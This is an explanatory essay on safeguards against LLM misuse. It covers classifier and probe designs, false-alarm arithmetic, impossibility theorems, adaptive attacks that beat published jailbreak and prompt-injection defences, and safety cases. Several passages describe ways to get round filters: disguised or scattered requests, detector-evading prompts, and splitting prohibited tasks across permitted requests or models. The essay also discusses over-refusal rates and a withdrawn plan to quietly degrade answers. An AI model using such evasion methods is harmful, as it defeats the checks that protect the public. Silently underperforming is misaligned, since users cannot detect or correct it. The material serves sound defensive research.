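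*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the older design. They could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or get the model to give an answer that made sense only to someone who had read the question. These disguises also made the model less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The gap between the two attack scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

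Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but took 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. The researchers then reduced the computing needed by screening everything with a smaller classifier and passing only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. A false alarm at the screening stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't block the user, so the smaller classifier can be set to flag more exchanges.

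The final design replaces the screening model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude is already computing. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe calculates

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high z means that the exchange looks harmful. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so it costs almost nothing.

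Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each exchange has only one label. A harmful and a harmless exchange can begin with the same sentences, and a probe that had to match the label at every token would learn to score those sentences as a coin toss. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position by

exp(average score at that position) / sum of the same quantity over all positions.

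A position with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. This weighting lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless. It also penalises confident false alarms heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm ends the reply.

When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. About 5.5% of traffic reached the classifier in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system recorded what it would have blocked.

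Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. They count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight weapons questions:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
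| Small screening classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses less compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. They found one in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak of the final design in 1,736 hours, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

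The researchers compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement in over-refusal. They measured the older design at 0.073% themselves, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. They also report that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks of the design with two separate classifiers in sequence.

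Detectors that read a model's activations are vulnerable if the attacker can read them too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusal. Knowing how it worked, they searched for prompts that would both jailbreak the model and look harmless to the detector, and succeeded at both in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, another small open model. Anthropic's probe is harder to attack this way because users can't see Claude's activations. It also reads every layer of the network, which leaves fewer places for a harmful signal to go unnoticed.

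### Fable 5's filters and its weaker substitute

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended in June 2026 after a US export-control order, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In cybersecurity, what the classifiers do depends on which of Anthropic's four categories a request falls into:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
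|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging a power or water system; hiding an intruder's tracks; spreading malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Moving from one hacked machine to others; testing payment systems or industrial controls for weaknesses | Block, until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing encryption protocols; gathering public information about a system | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
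| Benign | Installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic runs offline monitoring alongside the classifiers and doesn't limit it to one of these categories. A scan of public systems that a classifier allowed could therefore still be noticed later as part of a suspicious pattern.

Flagged requests go to a weaker Claude model. This was initially Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By August, Anthropic was using Opus 5 for flagged biology requests. The substitute model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. In the chat product, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which Anthropic warns may trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation.

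This makes a false alarm less disruptive, since a student who asks about cell division still gets an answer, and Opus can probably answer that question as well as Fable. It helps much less when someone needs Fable's additional abilities for legitimate work. It also relies on the substitute being too weak to cause serious harm, which Anthropic has to recheck each time it upgrades the substitute.

Anthropic originally planned to make Fable less effective, without telling the user, if someone seemed to be developing a frontier language model. Only the system card disclosed this. Willison describes a "huge outcry", after which Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback, with a stated reason for API customers. The change seems right, because a customer who unknowingly gets a worse answer can't correct for it. But a visible fallback also lets an attacker see when the classifier has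 fired, which makes trial and error easier.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 9.5 harmful conversations on average and about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

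9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) = 0.94%.

Catching all 10 would raise the share of flags that are correct to only about 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to nearly 9%. A developer that wants to increase this share therefore gains most by reducing false alarms, even if the classifier already looks accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to published systems. Anthropic's January 2026 design refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If only 10 of those million were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals were mistakes. Nobody outside the company knows the true number, but it would have to be more than 250 for most refusals to be correct. Zhang and colleagues report that their detector catches 95% of jailbreaks with a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. That is good by research standards, but it would produce about 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts.

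False alarms also affect some users more than others, since most people never ask about toxins or software exploits but a toxicologist may ask about toxins all day. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did. Harmless questions can also cause false alarms when their wording resembles that of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, which is much like what a thief might ask.

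Fable 5 had a far higher rate at launch. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A rate close to 5% would be about a hundred times the rate in the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a session can include many requests. Much of the difference was deliberate, because a wide safety margin let Anthropic release the model without waiting for more precise classifiers.

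On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 can now explain lab results and help doctors with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so professional biologists will have to wait for a verified-access scheme. The 85% figure includes correct fallbacks, so the drop is an improvement only if the classifier still catches the requests it should. Anthropic says it checked that the new version generally does.

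Retraining after the Amazon report made cybersecurity false alarms more common in ordinary coding, whereas Anthropic sharply reduced fallbacks in biology. The biology reduction was so large partly because Anthropic had started by blocking almost everything in that field. Its cybersecurity classifiers were already meant to make finer distinctions, so there may be fewer easy improvements left.

### After a filter fails

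Many harmful projects need more than one answer from the model, so monitoring, bans and patches can still stop a successful jailbreak before the project is finished.

Monitoring a user across conversations provides evidence that a filter on a single conversation can't. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an innocent user with 100 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more if the flags are independent. Repeated flags are therefore much better evidence of misuse than a single one. However, flags aren't independent for a user such as a virologist, whose ordinary work may set off the classifier every time. A developer that automatically banned users after three flags would lose many of the customers it most wants to serve, so someone has to read the flagged conversations.

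A banned attacker loses an account and some time. Bans work best against people with few accounts and little patience, and poorly against organised groups such as the reseller that returned to Claude within days.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that had defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It had shared the results with both companies beforehand, and each developed measures against this particular attack. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which suits this attack because it needed hundreds of thousands of queries. AISI's accounts were exempt from bans, but it expects that repeated flags would have got ordinary accounts banned. An attacker could avoid some of this by using many accounts, so the monitoring would also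 have to link accounts run by the same attacker.

AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI has also withheld some of the details. For most attackers, the classifiers are probably still about as hard to beat as before, at least until someone publishes a tool that automates the attack. CNAS considers the attack the start of an era in which jailbreaks are easier to find, which may be true for well-funded teams.

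To patch a jailbreak, the developer reproduces the reported attack, generates variations on it, retrains the classifier and checks the new version against harmless traffic. Patching a classifier is usually quicker than patching the main model, because the classifier is smaller and has only one job. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and plans to let government testers examine its new safeguards. AISI already looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems under voluntary arrangements, which it describes in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

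A patch helps most when it blocks prompts similar to the reported one as well. If it is too narrow, a small change to the prompt makes the attack work again, and if it is too broad, it increases over-refusal. CNAS argues that some gap will always remain, because a classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless from examples, and no set of examples covers every case.

Attackers can also take a refused request to another company's model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that this makes the weakest widely available model a danger to everyone. It found that every weakness in its July 2026 tests belonged to a known class of attack with existing defences. It has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up of defences that at least one developer already uses. A new attack could still break a model that meets this standard, but a prompt copied from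 a forum would no longer be enough to break it.

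## Whether robust refusal can be proved or shown by testing

A developer who calls a model's refusals robust could mean that no jailbreak exists, that testers looked for one and didn't find it, or that finding one would take more time or money than an attacker will spend. These claims need very different evidence.

To establish that no jailbreak exists, the developer would have to show that

J(S(x), g) = false for every input x and every prohibited kind of help g.

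Developers cannot test every input, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens. To guarantee refusal, they would need a mathematical proof that covers every input, and therefore a formal definition of harmful help. Random sampling is another obstacle. Language models normally give every possible token some probability, so a model that samples freely could in principle write anything. A realistic guarantee would be only that the chance of a successful attack stays below some limit for every input.

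The claim that testers found no jailbreaks requires a record of who searched, for how long, with what access, and what they would have counted as a success. The claim that jailbreaks are too hard for real attackers to find also requires an estimate of the resources those attackers can and will use. The second claim could be true of a model with thousands of jailbreaks, if they were all hard enough to find.

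### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

On June 9, 2026, NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2026), appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Within days of the announcement, US officials were reportedly demanding guardrails for Claude Fable 5 that nobody could bypass.

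Vassilev's 2025 preprint adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A checker takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev considers a prompt x that the developer's policy blocks, and the statement

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

If prompts can be any length, the policy blocks infinitely many of them, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt makes a longer prompt that should also be blocked. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Infinitely many blocked prompts are therefore not the output of any such program, and T is true of them.

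If the checker could verify T for one of them, someone could write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt x, and then outputs x. The program contains a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It outputs x but is far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts T. So the checker cannot verify some true statements of this form.

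That part of the argument is standard, but the step from there to jailbreaks fails. T is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that. In Vassilev's setup the policy already blocks x, so the proof does not produce a prompt that gets through. A system that refuses everything is a counterexample to the announced result, since it has a finite set of rules and no jailbreaks. A valid theorem would have to require that the system also be useful, and this one does not.

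Vassilev gives a second version for models with a limited context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. This version has the same gap. In one of its two cases, T is false for every blocked prompt, and the theorem holds only because no checker can verify a false statement.

The conclusion may still be true of useful systems. Vassilev's informal argument, that language is ambiguous and people can express a harmful request in endless ways, is more convincing than the theorem. NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. It recommends constant searching for new attacks, regular updates, and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that new attacks take too many resources to find. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working attack. It also doesn't estimate how long the search would take.

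### Bringing out behaviour that training has made rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, took a different route. People often summarise their result as saying that a prompt exists for any behaviour to which a model gives some probability, but the theorem needs more than that. It treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

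P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that P₋ behaves badly on average after any prompt, and that the two parts write differently enough to tell apart. The last condition means that each sentence drawn from P₋ provides, on average, more than β units of evidence (measured as a KL divergence) that the text came from P₋.

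The model then responds to a prompt somewhat like a detective weighing clues. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of that part by about e^β. To bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the badly behaved part's, an attacker needs a prompt of at most

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

In tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences, even though α is only about two in a billion. Training that made α another million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and showing the user the best-behaved one would add 0.7.

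Wolf and colleagues, unlike Vassilev, give a method, because their proof builds the prompt from text that P₋ would write. An attacker needs a source of such text, but nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The prompts worked within a few sentences. But the researchers tested only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and it is much easier to keep a model disagreeable than to get correct instructions for a weapon out of it.

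The assumption about P₋ is the hardest to accept for dangerous knowledge. It requires part of the model to keep giving harmful answers whatever the prompt, but a real model might start an answer and then stop. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights and no filter around it, so it is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone. Removing the knowledge would avoid the problem, and Wolf and colleagues suggest controlling the model's activations while it runs.

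They also found a possible drawback of safety training. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the safety-trained Llama than for the version with only pretraining. They conjecture that this holds generally, which would mean that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge text by its meaning. One of its arguments uses Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort every possible program into malware and harmless software.

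Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't confirm was safe might never let malware through, but it would block a lot of legitimate code.

Their other argument applies to replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, that a disguised text is as prohibited as the original if the user can reverse the disguise, and that the filter checks only the reply. For any prohibited text and any innocent-looking reply, some reversible transformation turns the text into the reply. "Good morning" could therefore be a greeting or a disguised prohibited text, and the filter can't distinguish the two from the reply alone. To be certain of stopping prohibited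 text, it would have to block every reply.

There is a transformation that turns a particular recipe into "Good morning", but an attacker would already need to know the recipe to specify it. In practice, attackers need a general code that works on text they haven't seen, and its output will often look odd enough for a filter to detect. Models also make mistakes when they use complicated codes, though tools that run programs can reduce those mistakes.

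The impossibility result is most useful as a guide to designing filters. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the reply together, and Anthropic's newer classifiers work this way. Such a filter still has to work out what the instructions in the prompt would do, which can be difficult. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

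None of these results shows how hard it is to find a jailbreak. Security normally requires that successful attacks be impractical to find, not that none exist. Anyone could in principle read an encrypted message by trying every key, but with a 128-bit key and a trillion guesses a second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years. Cryptographers have also spent decades studying how hard it is to find shortcuts. Developers have no comparable basis for saying how hard jailbreaks are to find, so they have to rely on testing.

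### When the attack comes before the defence

Many researchers test a new defence on a published list of attacks. A low success rate on that list doesn't rule out that an attacker who adapts to the defence could succeed more often, and it is even weaker evidence of robustness if the developer used those attacks, or similar ones, to build the defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how misleading this can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and revised the attacks based on how the defended system responded. They used three kinds of automated search as well as human attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated searches can find attacks that the scoring wrongly counts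 as successes.

| Defence | How it works | Intended to stop | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Jailbreaks | 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model's activations | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark or repeat trusted instructions | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 100% |
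| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a detector a secret test | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

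Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against a fixed set of attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through 2%, and spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as little as 1%. Combining several filters didn't stop the adaptive attacks either.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. On a subset of the tasks, people succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people's combined efforts with one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better. But a developer who tests only with automated attacks will miss some that people can find.

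Only two of the 12 defences were for jailbreaks, and the human contest covered only prompt injection. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the best commercial protection against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail, regardless of how much effort it took, so they gave attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a confidence score that outsiders can't usually see. Their results refute the original claims of robustness, but they don't show whether an attacker with ordinary resources could beat all of these defences.

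### The experience with image classifiers

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that other researchers quickly found incorrect or incomplete evaluations behind most proposed defences. According to Nasr and colleagues, the exception was adversarial training that searched for the strongest attack at every step. It protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

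Some defences looked strong because they were random. A tester who tries an attack once may see it fail by chance, but a real attacker can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness is often unnecessary and can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts. Language models usually sample their replies at random, so their testers face a similar problem.

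In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is harder to prove or test in language models than in image classifiers. Researchers on image classifiers could limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and count any wrong label as a successful attack. Jailbreak research has no agreed formal limit on the attacker or definition of success.

The strongest attack is also harder to find than in image classification, where gradient methods reliably found attacks that people couldn't. Text comes in separate tokens, which can't change by a tiny amount, so gradients are a much poorer guide and the best attacks often come from people. If testers use a model to judge the results and the defence contains a similar model, both can miss the same harmful replies, and the defence then gets an undeserved near-perfect score. Companies also often update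 their products without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They make a good case that the worst possible attack is hard to measure, but practical progress may still be possible, since expert testers have needed far longer to break some recent systems than older ones.

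### Certified defences and their limits

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and others developed for images in 2019, is a good example. The system adds random noise of strength σ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If at least a share p of noisy copies get that label, with p above one half, no change smaller than

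R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A typical colour image has about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of total size 1.16 alters each number by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The guarantee is real, but it doesn't cover someone who crops the picture.

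Aounon Kumar and others proposed a text version in 2023. In its simplest form, a filter checks the prompt and then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, adding up to 20 tokens to the end can't hide it, because one of the versions is the original request. But every prompt needs 21 checks, and each can raise a false alarm. The guarantee also covers only text added to the end, so an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request.

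Rando and colleagues see little hope of a broader guarantee for language models, because nobody has defined the set of attacks or the harm it should cover. For a single prompt, it is possible to prove an upper limit on the probability of a harmful reply. Kapoor and colleagues followed a model's most likely replies for eight tokens and didn't count the branches they dropped as safe. Adding the probability of the dropped branches to that of the harmful replies they found would give such a limit, if the judge made no mistakes. But if the kept branches covered 90% of the probability at each step, they would cover only 43% after eight steps, and the limit would be at least 57%.

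A proof also holds only under its assumptions. The title of the MELON paper calls the system a provable defence, but Nasr and colleagues point out that its protection relied on the attacker not knowing a hidden instruction.

### What a failed search shows

Nasr and colleagues write that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the best result is a serious attempt to break it that fails. The longer such an attempt lasts, the more it shows. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in h hours is

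e^(−λh).

Testers found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers in 1,736 hours. If their average rate had been one every 580 hours, the chance of finding none would have been about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that those testers would need at least several hundred hours, on average, to find one.

This result doesn't carry over to other testers or systems. CNAS contrasts it with the six hours that AISI needed in April to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. At a rate of one every 580 hours, a six-hour search would succeed about 1% of the time. The company, the subject area and the testers were all different, so the two results don't conflict. A new method can also change the rate for the same system, as AISI's automated attack did in February.

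If testers find no weakness, the defence may be strong, or the testers may have missed one. A developer could help distinguish these cases by planting a known flaw and seeing how many testers find it.

Bug bounties encourage people to keep looking for jailbreaks after a model is released, and they provide some evidence of what a jailbreak costs. If someone sells a working jailbreak for $5,000, an attacker who can find the seller doesn't need to spend more than that. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its 2025 contest, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, so the reward worked out to about $3 an hour. They evidently weren't working only for the money, so the size of the reward is a poor measure of what a jailbreak costs. A reward may also go unclaimed because someone who plans to use a jailbreak has little reason to report it.

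### From attacker effort to estimated risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper argues that getting past the safeguards takes so much time that the model adds little risk, but it doesn't claim that no jailbreaks exist.

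The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how much help each tester obtains over time. When a real user would be banned, the tester keeps the account, and the developer adds the time it would take to open a new one to the tester's recorded time. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

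These hours go into a model of how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed in that time. If N(t) people give up after time t, and s(t) is their chance of success, then

expected successes = sum over t of N(t) × s(t).

The following numbers are invented, for 1,000 would-be attackers:

| Time before giving up | People | Chance without the model | Chance with the model, no safeguards | Chance with the model and safeguards |
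|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 900 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Six months | 90 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Two years | 10 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes | – | 0.19 | 2.3 | 0.47 |

The model adds about 2.1 expected successes without safeguards and 0.28 with them. The developer compares the added harm with a limit it set in advance. After release, it keeps testing, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. If the forecast harm approaches the limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

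This is a much better use of test results than quoting a success rate, because it connects them to a decision. It also makes the assumptions easy to find, and several of them are weak.

The estimate of how long attackers persist comes partly from surveys of experts, who have few real cases to draw on. If the two-year group had 50 people instead of 10, the model would add 0.68 expected successes instead of 0.28, with the same safeguards. A few very determined attackers can therefore affect the estimate more than another hundred hours of testing.

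The safety case also assumes that individual testers are more capable, on average, than individual novices. That is reasonable for professional testers, but a novice doesn't have to find a jailbreak alone. Once somebody posts one, the time needed to get past the safeguards may fall from weeks to minutes for everyone. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by requiring the developer to estimate the risk if the safeguards suddenly stop working, and to correct the problem within a month. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon finding took less than three weeks, so a month may be realistic for a jailbreak the developer knows about. But the month doesn't begin until the developer learns of the jailbreak, and if attackers keep it secret, a user could save many answers before then.

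The set of requests has to represent what attackers will ask, including approaches the experts didn't think of. This seems achievable for well-known weapons but much harder for new compounds, like those in the venom and toxin projects that Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let through.

The most doubtful premise is that the model poses no serious risk except by helping novices. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. All five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved working scientists. A developer could write a second safety case for experts, but it would need testers at least as capable as a state laboratory's staff. Its estimates of how long attackers persist would also have to cover people who are paid to keep trying.

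## Harm assembled from permitted requests, and agents that act

Clymer and colleagues' safety case scores a model's answers to harmful requests one at a time. Refusal training and most safety classifiers similarly rely on a dangerous request, or the answer to it, looking dangerous by itself. An attacker can get around this by splitting a task into requests that the developer permits. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had first asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to press reports cited in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). A developer could not reasonably refuse all questions about fireworks law.

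### A prohibited task in permitted parts

Suppose an attacker wants prohibited help g and sends requests x₁, …, xₙ, which get the replies y₁, …, yₙ. The attacker then combines the replies by some method C, outside the developer's system. The attack works when

J(yᵢ, g) = false for every i, but J(C(y₁, …, yₙ), g) = true.

The attacker gets what the developer meant to withhold, although the system never produced it. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call this a jailbreak.

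The parts of a harmful task often need no disguise, because professionals ask for the same things. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents. They combined neutral abilities with specific details, such as a target, neither of which would justify a refusal alone. A program then split each task so that no single step contained both.

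An attacker can also divide the work between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on 300 tasks, each to write working code with a particular security flaw hidden in it. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, usually complied but wrote poor code. Alone, neither model succeeded on more than about 3% of tasks. When Opus did the difficult, harmless part and Llama did the easy, harmful part, they succeeded on 43%. Giving both parts to Llama raised its rate only from 2.0% to 3.3%, so the gain came from combining the models and not merely from dividing the task.

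GPT-4 judged the code, and no security expert checked it, so the exact rates are uncertain. But judging errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap. These models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on a weakness in Opus's refusals, because a model that refused every harmful request would still have done the harmless part.

Brown and Sabbaghi's team tested newer models on questions where a strong model's help should matter. From 4,800 candidates, they kept questions that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and several strong models with few refusals agreed on. Only 50 biology questions survived. The table shows how often an attacker got the right answer:

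| Model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the question helped most against GPT-5, which refused almost everything else. It worked no better than a jailbreak against Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were easier to jailbreak. Better refusals may therefore push attackers towards dividing their tasks. But the questions were multiple-choice, so an attacker could guess some answers correctly with little useful help. The answer treated as correct was also just the one the strong models agreed on.

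### Measuring what permitted answers reveal

A filter that labels each answer harmful or harmless can't register that an answer brings someone slightly closer to a prohibited one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the attacker learns instead. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a prohibited question before using the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. They define impermissible information leakage as

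p′ × log(p′ / p).

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by p′ gives about 0.02 for the first and 2.0 for the second. This difference makes sense because someone who is still almost certain to be wrong has gained little.

Glukhov and Han's team tested the idea by having small models attack a larger model whose inputs and outputs were filtered. The attacking model wrote harmless-looking sub-questions, extracted the useful part of each reply, and then answered the original question. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the average leakage on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a method that repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak prompt. The filter flagged the sub-questions 0.34 times per attack and the jailbreaks 1.15 times. The sub-questions clearly did better in three of the four comparisons across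 biology and chemistry, and the fourth result could have been chance.

A developer could try to limit the expected leakage from each answer to ε. If the answers add nothing to one another beyond their separate leakage, k answers leak at most kε. Keeping the total for ten questions below 0.2 would then require an ε of 0.02. One way to enforce this is to return the model's real answer with probability

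t = min(ε / L, 1),

where L is the most that any single answer could leak, and to return nothing the rest of the time. If L is 2, t is 1%, so an honest user whose question falls under this rule gets an answer one time in a hundred.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any method that keeps leakage below the limit restricts what an honest user can learn. The restriction is tightest when that user wants to know nearly the same things as the attacker. A vaccine researcher, for example, may want much of the same information as a weapon-maker, and so may be restricted more than a cook.

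The theorem doesn't show how large the trade-off is in practice. L is a maximum over every question and every attacker the developer considers, and nobody knows how to calculate it for a real model. Researchers can measure p when a small model answers a multiple-choice question, but not when a person is trying to make a weapon. The measure also depends on who is asking. An expert who already knows the answer has a p close to 1 and learns almost nothing, while the same reply could teach a novice a lot.

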